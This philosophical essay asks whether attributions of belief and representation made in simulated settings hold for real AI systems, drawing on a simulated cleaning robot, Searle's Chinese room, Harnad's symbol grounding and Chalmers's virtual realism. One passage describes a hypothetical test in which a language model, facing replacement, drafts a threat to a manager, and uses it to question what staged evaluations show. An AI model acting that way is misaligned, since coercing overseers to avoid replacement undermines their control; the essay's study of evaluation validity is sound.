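# Do Claims About Belief and Representation in Simulated Worlds Hold for Real AI Systems?

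## The question and the distinctions it needs

Philosophers and AI researchers often describe artificial systems in mental terms. They say that a program represents its surroundings, knows where an object is, or believes that a door is locked. Much of the support for such descriptions comes from simulated cases: an imagined agent in a thought experiment, a program that moves around a computer-generated world, a small network that has learned one game, or a language model (a program that has learned to continue text from a large number of examples) in a scenario that a tester made up. Whether the same conclusions hold for systems used in the real world is a separate question, and it matters in practice. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a system that believes a war has broken out differs greatly from one that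 has war as its goal. Anyone who wants to predict what the system will do needs to know which it is.

A manufacturer might use a simulated flat to train a cleaning robot's control network, a neural network that turns camera images and wheel readings into motor commands. The simulator keeps a file with the position of every piece of furniture, draws the images that the robot's camera would record, and works out when the simulated body hits something. The network gains reward when the robot collects dust and loses it when the robot hits something. After enough trials, it steers round the table on every run, and the engineers say that it "knows where the table is". They then copy the network into a physical robot in a real flat with a wooden table, and still say that it knows where the table is.

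Even in the simulator, good steering does not settle whether the sentence is true, because very different networks could steer equally well. A *route network* has memorised a path, such as forward three metres, left, then forward again. A *reflex network* has no path or memory, and turns away whenever something like a table leg fills part of the image. A *map network* keeps an internal record of the table's position, updates it when the table comes into view, and uses it to plan while the camera points elsewhere.

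As long as nobody touches the furniture, all three clean the floor without a scratch. Push the table half a metre to the side and the route network runs into it. Let the robot back towards the table with its camera facing away, and the reflex network runs into it. The map network passes both tests if it has had a look at the table since the move. It goes wrong in a different way. Someone moves the table while the robot is in the kitchen, and the robot comes back and steers round an empty patch of floor until the camera next catches the table. (The route network would also go round an empty patch, but it would do so forever.)

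### Content, representation and the possibility of error

The *content* of a state is what the state is about, here that the table stands two metres from the window. An *attribution* is an observer's claim that a system has a state with a certain content. The engineers' remark is one, and it might be false. *Behavioural fit* is the match between what a system does and what it would do if it had the attributed beliefs and goals. All three networks fit the engineers' remark perfectly in the untouched flat, but two of them stop fitting it after a small change. Fit therefore always holds over some range of circumstances, and an observer who has watched only the training runs has seen very little of that range.

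A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and affects what the system does. AI researchers often use the word for any pattern of activity inside a network, but this report follows Chalmers in reserving it for internal entities that stand for things in the world. Suppose a group of units in the reflex network varied with the table's position, but the motor commands never depended on those units. An engineer could read the position off the units, but they wouldn't count as a representation of it because they wouldn't affect where the robot went.

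A theory of content must allow for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the standard illustration. Joan sees a small fox in poor light and thinks that there is a cat. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever always causes it. Since a fox has just caused Joan's state, the state must mean "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. Every apparent mistake disappears in the same way. The same problem arises if a laundry rack with thin legs sets off the robot's table state. Either the robot has mistaken the rack for a table, or the state never meant "table" and means something like "thin-legged thing". A theory must distinguish these two cases to determine what the state is about.

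The philosopher Fred Dretske made the point precise with the notion of indication. In his analysis, an event of type R indicates a condition C only if C obtains and, given suitable background conditions, the probability of C given R, P(C | R), is 1. Nothing can indicate falsely under this definition, so representing, which can be false, must differ from indicating. Dretske therefore defined a representation as a state whose function is to indicate something, which it can fail to do.

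The cleaning robot's network encountered only simulated tables in training, and its states acquired whatever jobs they have there. The job of its table state might be to indicate an entry in the simulator's file, tables of any sort, or brown rectangles in an image. These occur together in the simulator, so the choice between them matters only once the robot is in a real flat, where a table has no entry in the simulator's file and, if it is made of glass, may not appear as a brown rectangle.

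### Belief and knowledge

A *belief* is a state of taking something to be true that guides action. It need not involve reflection; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of believing that a coffee mug is on the desk. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief divides a belief's causal role into three conditions. First, evidence typically produces or revises the belief. Second, the belief disposes its owner to act in ways that would satisfy the owner's desires if the belief were true. Third, the belief is taken as given in further reasoning. The map network plausibly meets the first two conditions, because a glimpse of the table changes the record and the record changes the path. Whether it meets the third depends on whether the record ever combines with others, for example when the locations of the table and the charger together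 imply that the short route to the charger is blocked.

A belief does not have to be true to play this role. The same entry describes an experiment in which researchers gave smokers cigarettes with or without nicotine and misled half of each group about which kind they had. The smokers' beliefs about the nicotine affected their cravings more than the nicotine itself did.

Content alone does not make a state a belief either. A robot that has "there is no dust under the table" as a goal drives under the table and cleans, while a robot that has it as a belief stays away. An engineer who knows only that the network contains a state with that content cannot tell which the robot will do.

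Chalmers also separates attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as a sleeper's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, he places the active ones in the activations (the momentary activity of the units) and the standing ones in the weights (the connection strengths learned in training). This distinction matters for the robot because the engineers copy the weights but not the activations. The robot keeps what the network learned about tables in general, but it must form a new record of where a particular table stands, unless training in a single flat has stored that flat's layout in the weights. In that case, the robot arrives in the real flat with something like a belief about a room it has never been in.

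*Knowledge* requires more than true belief. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, but a workable one is true belief that is not true by luck, for instance because a reliable process produced it. Suppose the training flat's layout is stored in the weights, the network ignores its camera when locating the table, and the owner of the real flat happens to have put the table in the same spot. The belief is true and the steering is faultless, but the robot does not know where the table is, since it would have had the same belief if the table had stood against the other wall. So "it knows where the table is" can be false in the real flat for separate reasons. There may be no representation at all, or the representation may be about the wrong thing, false, or true by accident. Each possibility needs a different test, and steering in an undisturbed flat tests for hardly any of them.

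### Belief without consciousness

The definitions so far mention causes, effects and truth, so an engineer can check them without settling whether it feels like anything to be the robot. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) support separating belief from consciousness by imagining contact with an advanced alien species. They argue that we could plausibly know its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. The case shows that we are willing to attribute belief first and ask about consciousness later. It is weaker evidence that belief never depends on consciousness, because someone who thinks it does will say that our confidence about the aliens was premature.

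A more cautious approach is to drop the loaded words where they cause trouble. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat, which may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense but plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. He calls such states generalised propositional attitudes and uses them to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly uses precise, common-sense notions of belief and knowledge for AI systems, without assuming that these systems have minds or are conscious. It acknowledges that no theory of belief is generally accepted.

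Some philosophers reject the separation between intentional states (states that are about something) and consciousness. John Searle, whom Kriegel quotes, held that only a being capable of conscious intentional states can have intentional states at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, phenomenal intentionality theory ties every intentional state to conscious ones. Eric Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief, so on his view a machine without experience could be at most a borderline believer.

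### Simulated agents and real programs in virtual worlds

"Simulated robot" can mean two things. A *simulated agent* is only modelled, as a storm is in a weather model. An *agent in a virtual environment* is a real running program whose inputs and outputs connect it to a computer-generated world. The cleaning robot in training has parts of both kinds. Its chassis is only modelled and has no mass, but its control network is real and carries out the same computation it will later perform in the physical machine.

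Chalmers makes a similar distinction for people in Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an extract from his book *Reality+*. He counts someone as being in a simulation if their sensory inputs come from it and their motor outputs go to it. Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, has a biological brain in a pod outside the simulation, and Chalmers calls such a being a biosim. A pure sim is entirely simulated, including its brain. The control network is not biological, but like Neo's brain it is outside the simulation and connected to it. Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) place virtual toddlers in virtual worlds to study how minds form concepts. In *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, they note the same arrangement in their own work, where the software that runs the toddler is outside the toddler's world. They leave open whether such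 agents are synthetic minds or mere simulations, like simulated hurricanes.

People confuse the two senses in both directions. Some conclude that a simulated robot knows nothing because a simulated storm makes nothing wet. The comparison fits the robot's chassis, but applying it to the control network requires a further premise. Others conclude that the simulated flat contains believers because the network really does process information about the table. But the flat may also contain a simulated resident who follows a scripted path from sofa to fridge and has a line in a file that reads "thinks there is milk", and facts about the control network don't support any claim about her.

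### Four kinds of transfer

*Transfer* means inferring that a conclusion about a simulated case also holds for an actual system. At least four different inferences fit that description.

Some arguments draw conclusions about real machines from thought experiments. Searle imagined memorising a program that could exchange letters in Chinese and following its rules by the shapes of the symbols alone. He argued that because he would still understand no Chinese, no computer understands Chinese merely by running that program. Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, accepts the argument but limits it to systems that supposedly understand purely because of the program they run. He excludes devices such as light sensors, which do more than manipulate symbols. Anyone applying Searle's result to a real machine must therefore first show that the machine fits the description in the thought experiment.

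The cleaning robot is the example of a transfer from a virtual to a physical environment in which the same network is used in both. Oved and colleagues observe that engineers build virtual robots mainly to save money while designing physical ones, and that the virtual worlds copy the physics that matters for the robot's functioning. Somebody has to decide in advance which physics that is, and the network can't learn about glare or deep carpet from a simulator that leaves them out.

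An inference from a small model in a toy world to a large deployed system also has to account for the difference in scale. The simulated town of Smallville illustrates the difficulty, although the language model behind its residents was not small. Each resident is a program that records its observations as English sentences in a file called the memory stream and uses the language model to make plans from them. One resident had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and went round inviting everyone in town. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in the file play the role of beliefs, and they extend this conclusion to other systems with a very similar architecture. That restriction is sensible. The candidate beliefs in Smallville are easy to find because they are in a file in English. In a large system, much of what guides behaviour may be stored in the weights rather than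 written out in sentences.

Lastly, testers use staged scenarios to predict how a model will behave in real use. Suppose a tester gives a language model the inbox of an invented company, containing an announcement that another system will replace the model that night, and the model drafts a threat to the manager. The tester concludes that the model would threaten a real manager. This follows only if the model took the inbox for a real one. If it treated the inbox as a test or fiction, the draft is evidence of what it writes in tests or fiction, and its behavior in real use might be better or worse.

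### Four views and four disputed points

Harnad holds that a purely computational thinker has no beliefs, because its symbols lack *grounding*, a connection that lets them be about things without an outside interpreter. Virtual realists reply that virtual objects are real digital objects and that an agent can have real beliefs about them. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if, and because, attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Representationalists require an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. Which view to accept, and what follows for actual machines, depends on what theorems about ideal agents prove, what researchers can read from a system's internal states, what carries over from a simulator to the physical world, and what a language model takes to be real during a test.

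## The view that a simulated thinker has no beliefs

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but if a user asks, the program prints "no" because the programmers have supplied general information about restaurants. Some AI researchers concluded that such a machine literally understands the story. The view that a simulated thinker has no beliefs began as an objection to that conclusion.

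### The Chinese room and the simulated storm

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested the conclusion by imagining himself in the computer's place. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for which shapes to hand back in response. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and questions, and the shapes he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

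Searle argues that a computer "has a syntax but no semantics". It follows rules for handling symbols by their shape, but nothing in it makes a symbol stand for a hamburger, and any meaning comes from the programmers and users. He accepts that machines can think, because he counts the brain as a machine, and he expects that an artefact with the brain's causal powers would think too. But he rejects the claim that running the right program is enough for thought.

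Searle adds that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to "leave us all drenched", and asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. This comparison is weaker than the Chinese room argument, because simulating some activities also performs them. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives correct sums, and a simulated chess player can beat real opponents. Belief might be more like adding than like being wet. Searle would say that even the calculator only adds for its users, since it displays "4" without knowing that "4" means four. But that answer assumes what the Chinese room argument was supposed to show about meaning, so the rainstorm comparison gives Searle's view no independent support.

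The best-known objection to the Chinese room is the *systems reply*. According to this reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the program. Nothing in the system would then be outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He also objects that if an input, an output and a program between them were enough for a mind, his stomach would have one.

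Searle's answer assumes that a person understands whatever a system inside that person understands. Suppose Searle has memorised the rules, and someone hands him a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. He applies the rules, writes back an anxious question about the exits, and stays in his chair. A defender of the systems reply would say that two sets of beliefs now share one body, and that only one set includes a belief about the fire. Searle would say that nothing in him took the note to be about a fire. On either description, he would write the same question and stay seated, so the case doesn't decide between them.

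Harnad agrees with Searle but admits that the argument isn't a proof. He thinks it possible, but about as likely as clairvoyance, that Searle's head contains a second mind that understands Chinese. He also allows that a computer running the program might understand Chinese, but only because of some physical detail of that computer, which would contradict the claim that the program alone is enough for understanding.

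### Harnad's argument from the virtual solar system

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, turned the storm comparison into a more careful argument. He defines computation as manipulating symbols by rules that apply to their shapes, which are arbitrary in relation to what the symbols mean. A simulation of the solar system consists of such symbols. Programmers can encode the planets and the laws of physics in such detail that every property of the real solar system has a counterpart in the computer and the program predicts the planets' positions far into the future, but nothing in the computer has a planet's mass or orbits a sun. Any interpretation of the symbols as planets with mass and orbits comes from the people reading them. Harnad calls the simulation a "symbolic oracle", meaning that people can consult it about the solar system but it isn't itself a solar system.

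He then considers a virtual pen pal, a program whose letters match a real person's for a lifetime. Like the virtual solar system, it consists of symbols that people can interpret, in this case as thoughts, so on his view it thinks no more than the virtual solar system moves. He suspects that people resist this conclusion because they can see that nothing is moving in the computer but can't see whether anything is thinking. He replies that gravity isn't visible either, yet nobody believes the simulation contains any.

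Chris Langton, an artificial-life researcher, once put a harder case to Harnad in a pub in Flanders. Suppose programmers encoded the early biosphere and let simulated evolution run until it produced simulated versions of the two men having that same conversation. Harnad accepted that every property of the real scene could have a counterpart in the program, but still denied that anything in it would be alive or thinking. He argues that a complete description of the pub is still only a description, whether it sits in a book or a computer keeps updating it, though the computer makes this slightly harder to see.

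The argument depends on the claim that readable symbols don't already amount to thoughts. Harnad supports this claim with the Chinese room and the *symbol grounding problem*, the problem of how a system's symbols could be about things without somebody outside to interpret them. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary looks up one unknown character and finds only others, so even correct definitions never connect the characters to the things they stand for. *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (Harnad, 1993) distinguishes this problem from the worry that the symbols might have several interpretations. Even if only one interpretation fitted, it would still come from the interpreter, whereas a person's thoughts mean what they mean whether or not anyone interprets them.

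### Synthetic systems, sensors and the Total Turing Test

Harnad does not object to artificial minds as such. He distinguishes *virtual* systems, which are purely computational, from *synthetic* ones, which may be made of unusual materials but interact with the world in the relevant way. A synthetic heart pumps blood, unlike a simulated one. Attaching equipment to a simulation doesn't automatically make it synthetic. In *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering*, Harnad (1994) imagines a virtual-reality rig that gives its user the heat, sight and smell of a forest fire. The rig is part of the real world but, he says, "the wrong part". It can fool a person, but its simulated fire can't spread to a tree.

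Sensors matter to him because the Chinese room argument doesn't work against them. A sensor is a *transducer*, a device that converts one form of energy into another, as a camera's sensor turns light into electrical signals. Suppose an engineer claims to have built a machine that really sees. To refute the claim with the Chinese room argument, Searle would have to do everything the machine does without seeing. If he only processed the numbers the sensor delivers, he would see nothing, but he would have left out part of the machine, so he wouldn't have shown that the whole machine doesn't see. If he also did the sensor's job by looking at the scene, he would be seeing.

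Searle thinks that adding cameras makes no difference. When researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, he imagined sitting inside the robot. The camera's output reaches him as more Chinese symbols, the symbols he sends out move the limbs, and he knows neither fact. He would understand nothing, and he concludes that the robot wouldn't either. By Harnad's reasoning, Searle is again doing only part of what the robot does. This is close to the systems reply, since it says that ignorance in a part doesn't show ignorance in the whole. Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that he had memorised the rulebook, but he can't memorise a camera. Harnad's point blocks Searle's argument against robots, but it doesn't show that a robot understands anything, since even an automatic door has a light sensor.

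For that reason Harnad proposes a much harder test than Turing's. To pass the ordinary Turing Test, a machine must exchange written messages as a person would. To pass Harnad's *Total Turing Test*, a robot must also recognise, sort, handle and describe objects as well as any person can, and its words must fit its actions. A robot that says "the cat is on the mat" must be able to find the cat, tell it from a dog and lift it off the mat. It would still use the word "cat" to pick out cats if nobody read its output, so the link between the word and the animal wouldn't depend on an interpreter.

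Interaction of this kind also gives a robot a way to be wrong. Harnad imagines a forager that lives on mushrooms and must avoid very similar toadstools. Mistakes make it ill or leave it hungry, and these consequences train its internal detectors to pick out features that separate the two. The features are provisional and may fail in a new territory. Harnad sets aside what the mushrooms "really" are, which leaves part of the problem of error unsolved. A cleaning robot receives the same penalty for bumping into a laundry rack as for bumping into a table, so the feedback alone doesn't determine whether its internal state means "table" or "thin-legged thing".

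Harnad says that grounding isn't the same as meaning, and that nobody can prove it necessary or sufficient for meaning. An ungrounded program might have meanings of its own, and a robot that passed the Total Turing Test might have none, though he is betting that passing is enough. His argument therefore gives a reason not to infer beliefs from readable symbols, but it doesn't prove that a virtual thinker has no beliefs.

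### Chalmers's reply from causal organisation

One objection to Harnad's comparison with a book is that a running program, unlike a book, does things. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) makes this objection precise by defining what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Suppose a simple machine has rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that in state S with input I it moves to state S′ and gives output O′. A physical system implements the machine if there is a mapping f from physical states, inputs and outputs to formal ones that meets the following condition for every rule. Whenever the system is in a physical state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes it to enter a state s′ and produce an output o′ with f(s′) = S′ and f(o′) = O′.

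The condition covers rules that the system never uses, so it is about what the system would do as well as what it does. Searle claimed that under a suitable interpretation his wall runs a word processor. An interpreter can label the wall's states after the fact so that they match one run of the program, but the wall wouldn't have responded correctly to a different keystroke. People also choose the labels for a computer's states, but they don't choose whether one state would cause another, and to that extent a running program differs from a book.

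Chalmers then defines an *organisational invariant* as a property that survives any change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Flying isn't one, since an aeroplane on the ground can keep the same internal pattern. Digestion isn't one either, since a stomach would stop breaking down food if a surgeon gradually replaced its parts with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern. Chalmers argues that most mental properties are organisational invariants. A state is a belief because of its causal role, and a system with the same pattern of interactions has states that play the same roles. So although a simulated storm isn't wet, because wetness depends on water, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would have beliefs, since it copies the organisation they depend on.

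He makes an exception for properties that depend partly on the environment. A system that knows something no longer knows it after being moved to a place where it isn't true. On some accounts, the content of a belief also depends on surroundings. Organisation supplies only the internal contribution to such properties. This is a large exception for the question about simulated agents. Two robots might have identical networks, one connected to a simulator's file and the other to a room with a wooden table in it. Organisational invariance wouldn't settle whether their states were about the same thing, so it answers the storm comparison much better than the grounding problem.

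In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) replies directly to Chalmers. He agrees that a computer running a program is a real physical system with real causes and effects, but objects that it has the wrong causal structure. A planet at distance r from a star of mass M accelerates towards it at GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant. A computer simulating the planet contains voltages, which obey the equations of electronic circuits, and people read some patterns of voltage as numbers that approximate r. Nothing inside the computer is at distance r from anything of mass M, and the hardware obeys the wrong differential equations to be a solar system.

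A simulated planet doesn't really orbit, because orbiting requires particular physical quantities. The same reasoning applies to belief only if believing also requires such quantities, and Chalmers denies that it does. Harnad disagrees because he holds that thinking feels like something, and that feeling may be a physical property like heat, which a computation can mirror but not produce. Chalmers argues against this with a thought experiment in which engineers replace parts of a person's brain with silicon chips that do the same job. If the person's experience changed, the person couldn't notice, which Chalmers finds absurd. Harnad answers that the person would be unable to notice only because Chalmers stipulated from the start that nothing the person does would change.

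Neither side of that exchange settles whether a program could have beliefs without feeling anything. Harnad's remaining argument against beliefs of that kind is mainly the grounding problem.

### The concession about differential equations

At the end of his 1993 paper on artificial life Harnad limits his argument to finite, discrete symbol systems. A system that obeyed the same differential equations as a living thing would count for him as synthetic, not virtual. How much he has conceded depends on what "the same" means. A weight on a spring and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor obey equations of the same form:

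m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0

L·q″ + R·q′ + q/C = 0

Here x is the weight's displacement and q is the charge on the capacitor. The mass m, friction c and stiffness k in the first equation correspond to the inductance L, resistance R and inverse capacitance 1/C in the second. If having equations of the same form is enough, the circuit is a synthetic spring, and Harnad has accepted something like Chalmers's principle for continuous systems. If the variables must also be the same physical quantities, the circuit isn't a spring, since it can't push anything. His example of the synthetic heart, which counts because it moves actual blood, suggests the stricter reading.

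On either reading, the concession does not cover a program on an ordinary digital computer. But the looser reading has the odd result that an analogue circuit that obeyed a brain's equations might think, while a digital machine that matched the circuit to nine decimal places would not. Harnad would then have to explain why such a small numerical difference matters so much.

### The cleaning robot before and after installation

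During training, the images that reach the cleaning robot's network come from the simulator's file. Harnad discusses neural networks that receive symbols describing a scene instead of the scene itself. He says such a network's activity may correlate with those symbols, but the symbols are also ungrounded, so the correlation connects the network only to more symbols. On that view, the robot's table state is not about any table, and the engineers are wrong to say that the network knows or believes where the table is, whether the network has memorised a route or keeps a map.

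The storm comparison can't support this verdict, because the control network is a real program. Harnad has to argue instead that nothing connects the network's states to tables. A critic can reply that the states are at least connected to the file. If someone deletes the table's entry, the next image and the steering both change, whether or not an engineer is there to interpret anything. Harnad could accept this and say that the states are then about file entries at most. That answer weakens the critic's case less if, as Chalmers holds, virtual objects are real digital objects.

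After installation, light from a wooden table falls on a real camera, so the Chinese room argument no longer applies to the whole system. The table state now depends on tables without an interpreter's help. Harnad still wouldn't say that the robot has beliefs. He calls a network "situated" if it takes in actual sensory projections and analyses the layout of a scene, but reserves "grounded" for systems with symbols that combine, as "horse" and "stripes" combine to define "zebra". A cleaning robot may have no such symbols, and it is nowhere near passing the Total Turing Test. He also doubts that anyone can use a simulation to establish in advance what it takes to pass.

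Harnad is also unsure about the robot's basic design, a digital program with sensors and motors attached. He calls it an empirical question whether a robot with a purely computational core could pass the Total Turing Test, but he thinks it unlikely because he takes sensing and acting to be most of what the brain does, "through and through".

The harder problem for the view is that installing the network in a robot doesn't change its weights. Suppose the owner unplugs the camera overnight while the map network keeps its record of the table. If the record is still about the table at midnight, a working connection isn't necessary, and a past connection or the ability to restore one must be enough. But during training the network could already have steered round real tables if someone had plugged it into a camera and wheels. Harnad can answer that this ability belongs to the whole robot, which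 didn't exist during training. That answer is consistent, but it implies that two networks with identical internal states can differ in whether they are connected to the world in the right way, so an engineer couldn't detect the difference by examining only those states.

### Language models with cameras or bodies

Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, says that large language models have only verbal capacity. He says that people ground some words directly, by learning through trial and error to do the right thing with the right kind of object, and ground others indirectly, through definitions that use words they have already grounded. Studies of dictionaries suggest that as few as 1,000 directly grounded words might be enough to define all the rest. Harnad holds that a language model has no directly grounded words, and produces sensible text only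 because it has extracted patterns from an enormous amount of writing by people who do. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, say that the models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. Harnad agrees that they don't solve it, but calls what they do cheating.

In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad quotes a correspondent who objects that blind people know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them, and that a language model might be in the same position. Harnad replies that blind people connect what they hear to their own experience of touching, hearing and moving, so the fair comparison would be with someone who had never sensed or done anything. He adds that people can still learn about the world from an ungrounded model, just as they can from a dictionary that doesn't understand its definitions, as long as they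 have grounded the words in it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model's training history can connect its states to the world. Harnad disagrees, insisting that grounding requires the capacity to recognise and handle the things themselves.

Harnad doesn't think a camera alone is enough for grounding. His blog post *Doing and Feeling* presents an exchange in which a user shows the language model Claude a diagram of two triangles and asks for an angle. Harnad comments that such models are still very poor at processing images, and that "of course it is blind". Better models could make the first remark out of date, but the second doesn't depend on performance. The model receives a diagram as numbers in a file, much as Searle receives the output of the robot's camera. If engineers connected a live camera, the system would include a transducer, and Harnad's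 own argument would protect it from Searle's. He could still object that the system only names what it sees, because he now says that grounding requires acting on things as well as receiving input from them.

Harnad is more open to giving a language model a body. He writes that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it", provided that it could learn to recognise and handle the things its basic vocabulary refers to, and came near human scale. This seems to conflict with his claim that grounding comes only from the sensorimotor ground up, and with his earlier criticism of researchers who build a symbol system first and connect it to the world afterwards. The statements are compatible if the order of training matters less than what the robot eventually learns by acting. In that case, adding arms to a finished language model grounds none of its words at first,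 even if it talks fluently about cups. "Cup" becomes grounded once the robot has learned to tell cups from bowls through failed grasps and spilled coffee, and once what it says about a cup changes when someone moves the cup. If the robot does all this practice in a simulator, "cup" remains ungrounded by Harnad's criterion until the robot can handle an actual cup.

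## The view that agents in virtual worlds have real beliefs

Harnad says that a robot that has handled only simulated cups has no beliefs about cups. Even if he is right, virtual realists say, the robot can have true beliefs about virtual cups, which they regard as real objects inside a computer. Their view takes up an older puzzle about what people's words would mean if a computer had supplied all their experiences.

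### Putnam's brain in a vat

In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a brain that has always floated in a vat of nutrients. A computer sends its nerve endings the signals a body would have sent, and adjusts them whenever the brain tries to move. The brain has the experience of walking through a forest, and it thinks "there is a tree". This thought seems false, because there is no forest.

Putnam argued that when a brain in a vat uses the word "tree", the word doesn't refer to trees. Neither the brain nor anyone it has talked to has ever come across a tree, and having the right mental pictures isn't enough to make a word refer to trees. If the word refers to anything, it refers to something the brain interacts with, such as the electrical impulses that produce tree experiences or the part of the program that sends them. In that case, the brain may well be right when it thinks "there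 is a tree", because that part of the program is running.

Putnam had already argued in 1975 that reference depends on surroundings. He described Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is made of XYZ instead of H2O. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth might have identical internal states, but when they think about water, one thinks about H2O and the other about XYZ. If so, nobody can work out the full content of a belief from the believer's internal states alone.

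### Chalmers's argument from structure

In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers defends a more optimistic view that he calls simulation realism. He says that if we have spent our whole lives in a computer simulation, the objects around us are still real. Someone in that position who thinks there is a table in the kitchen is right, even if they don't know that tables consist of bits.

In the first of the argument's two parts, Chalmers identifies virtual objects with digital ones. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, explains the reasoning with a girl called Tina, who gets a headset and a virtual cat for Christmas. The cat purrs when she pets it, and it seems to affect both her and other things in its virtual room. These effects really come from a data structure, which is an organised set of bits that the computer's hardware physically realises. Chalmers concludes that the cat is that data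 structure, or is at least made up of it.

Chalmers then relies on *structuralism* to argue that data structures can make ordinary beliefs true. He says in *Structuralism and the Limits of Skepticism* that ordinary truths are equivalent to truths about patterns of cause and effect, along with some truths about conscious experience. On this view, being red is having the sort of property that normally causes reddish experiences, and being a photon is doing whatever photons do in physics. A computation can have any pattern of cause and effect, so a sufficiently detailed simulation contains things that do what photons and tables do, and those things are photons and tables for its inhabitants.

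The structure must be causal for this argument to work. Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that we learn almost nothing about the world from a purely logical structure, because any collection with the right number of members has that structure under some choice of relations. Chalmers avoids this problem by requiring the relations to be causal, much as he did to deny that Searle's wall runs a word processor. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the structuralist premise itself. Someone who thinks being a table takes more than having a certain place in a causal pattern can accept that the data structure is real but deny that it makes "there is a table" true.

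Champagne (2026), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, objects that Chalmers argues from an idealised simulation, one that is perfect and permanent. The cleaning robot's simulator is neither perfect nor permanent, and its tables have positions and edges but perhaps no weight or smell. Chalmers allows for this by saying that if only some of the structure is present, only some of the beliefs are true. Champagne's objection is therefore less serious for a simple agent than for a person. A person's belief that there is a table comes with many expectations about wood, weight and what happens if the table catches fire. The map network's belief, if it has one, may amount to little more than the expectation that something at a certain place will stop the wheels, and even a crude simulator can make that true.

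### Horgan's objection about space

Chalmers reports an objection from the philosopher Terry Horgan, who holds that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties such as shape and distance, and that we attribute those properties to the things around us. A brain in a vat has the same experiences and so attributes the same properties. But a data structure isn't round or two metres away, so on Horgan's view the brain is wrong about nearly everything it seems to see.

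Chalmers answers by comparing space with colour. We experience an apple as having a simple, primitive redness spread over its surface, but science has found no such property. He calls such properties Edenic, after the Garden of Eden. Apples are still red in the ordinary sense, because they have whatever physical property plays the role of redness. We also experience space as Euclidean and independent of any frame of reference. Modern physics describes it as neither, yet Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If beliefs about height can remain true despite that discovery, Chalmers argues, they could also remain true if we discovered that digital relations play the role of space.

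Horgan replies that something can play the causal role of space without being eligible to be what our spatial beliefs refer to. Chalmers finds Horgan's restrictions on eligibility unclear and poorly justified. He is right that Horgan can no longer rely on the strong intuition that the brain in the vat is deceived, since Chalmers has accepted that the brain's Edenic picture is false. But he hasn't shown that anything with the right causal role must count as space.

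The cleaning robot may have no experiences. If so, Horgan's objection doesn't apply to it, because the network has no acquaintance with spatial properties that could make its beliefs false. But part of Chalmers's account doesn't apply either, because he picks out space partly by its power to cause spatial experiences. The part that still applies is the role of space in motion and interaction, which is that things change location continuously and nearby things affect each other more.

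Christopher Peacocke, another critic, doubts that this remaining role is enough. He imagines a flat world of sounds in which each sound can affect only sounds of similar pitch. Pitch then limits interaction as distance does, and sounds can move up and down in pitch, yet pitch isn't a dimension of space. Chalmers replies that if one of the three dimensions we see and move in turned out to be pitch, we would conclude that space partly consists of pitch. He admits that this is less clear if pitch plays no part in anyone's spatial perception. So it is uncertain whether an unconscious network in a simulator has beliefs about distance or only about some digital quantity that behaves like distance, though either would be a belief about something real.

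### Beisbart's objection about simulated galaxies

Beisbart objects that Chalmers's argument implies that too many things are real. Cosmologists run simulations in which particles of dark matter attract one another and form clumps that look like galaxies. Such a clump has a digital basis, just as Tina's cat does, and it affects other clumps. If the cat is a real virtual object, then so is the simulated galaxy, and so are the many other objects that scientists simulate, including massless levers and particles with no size.

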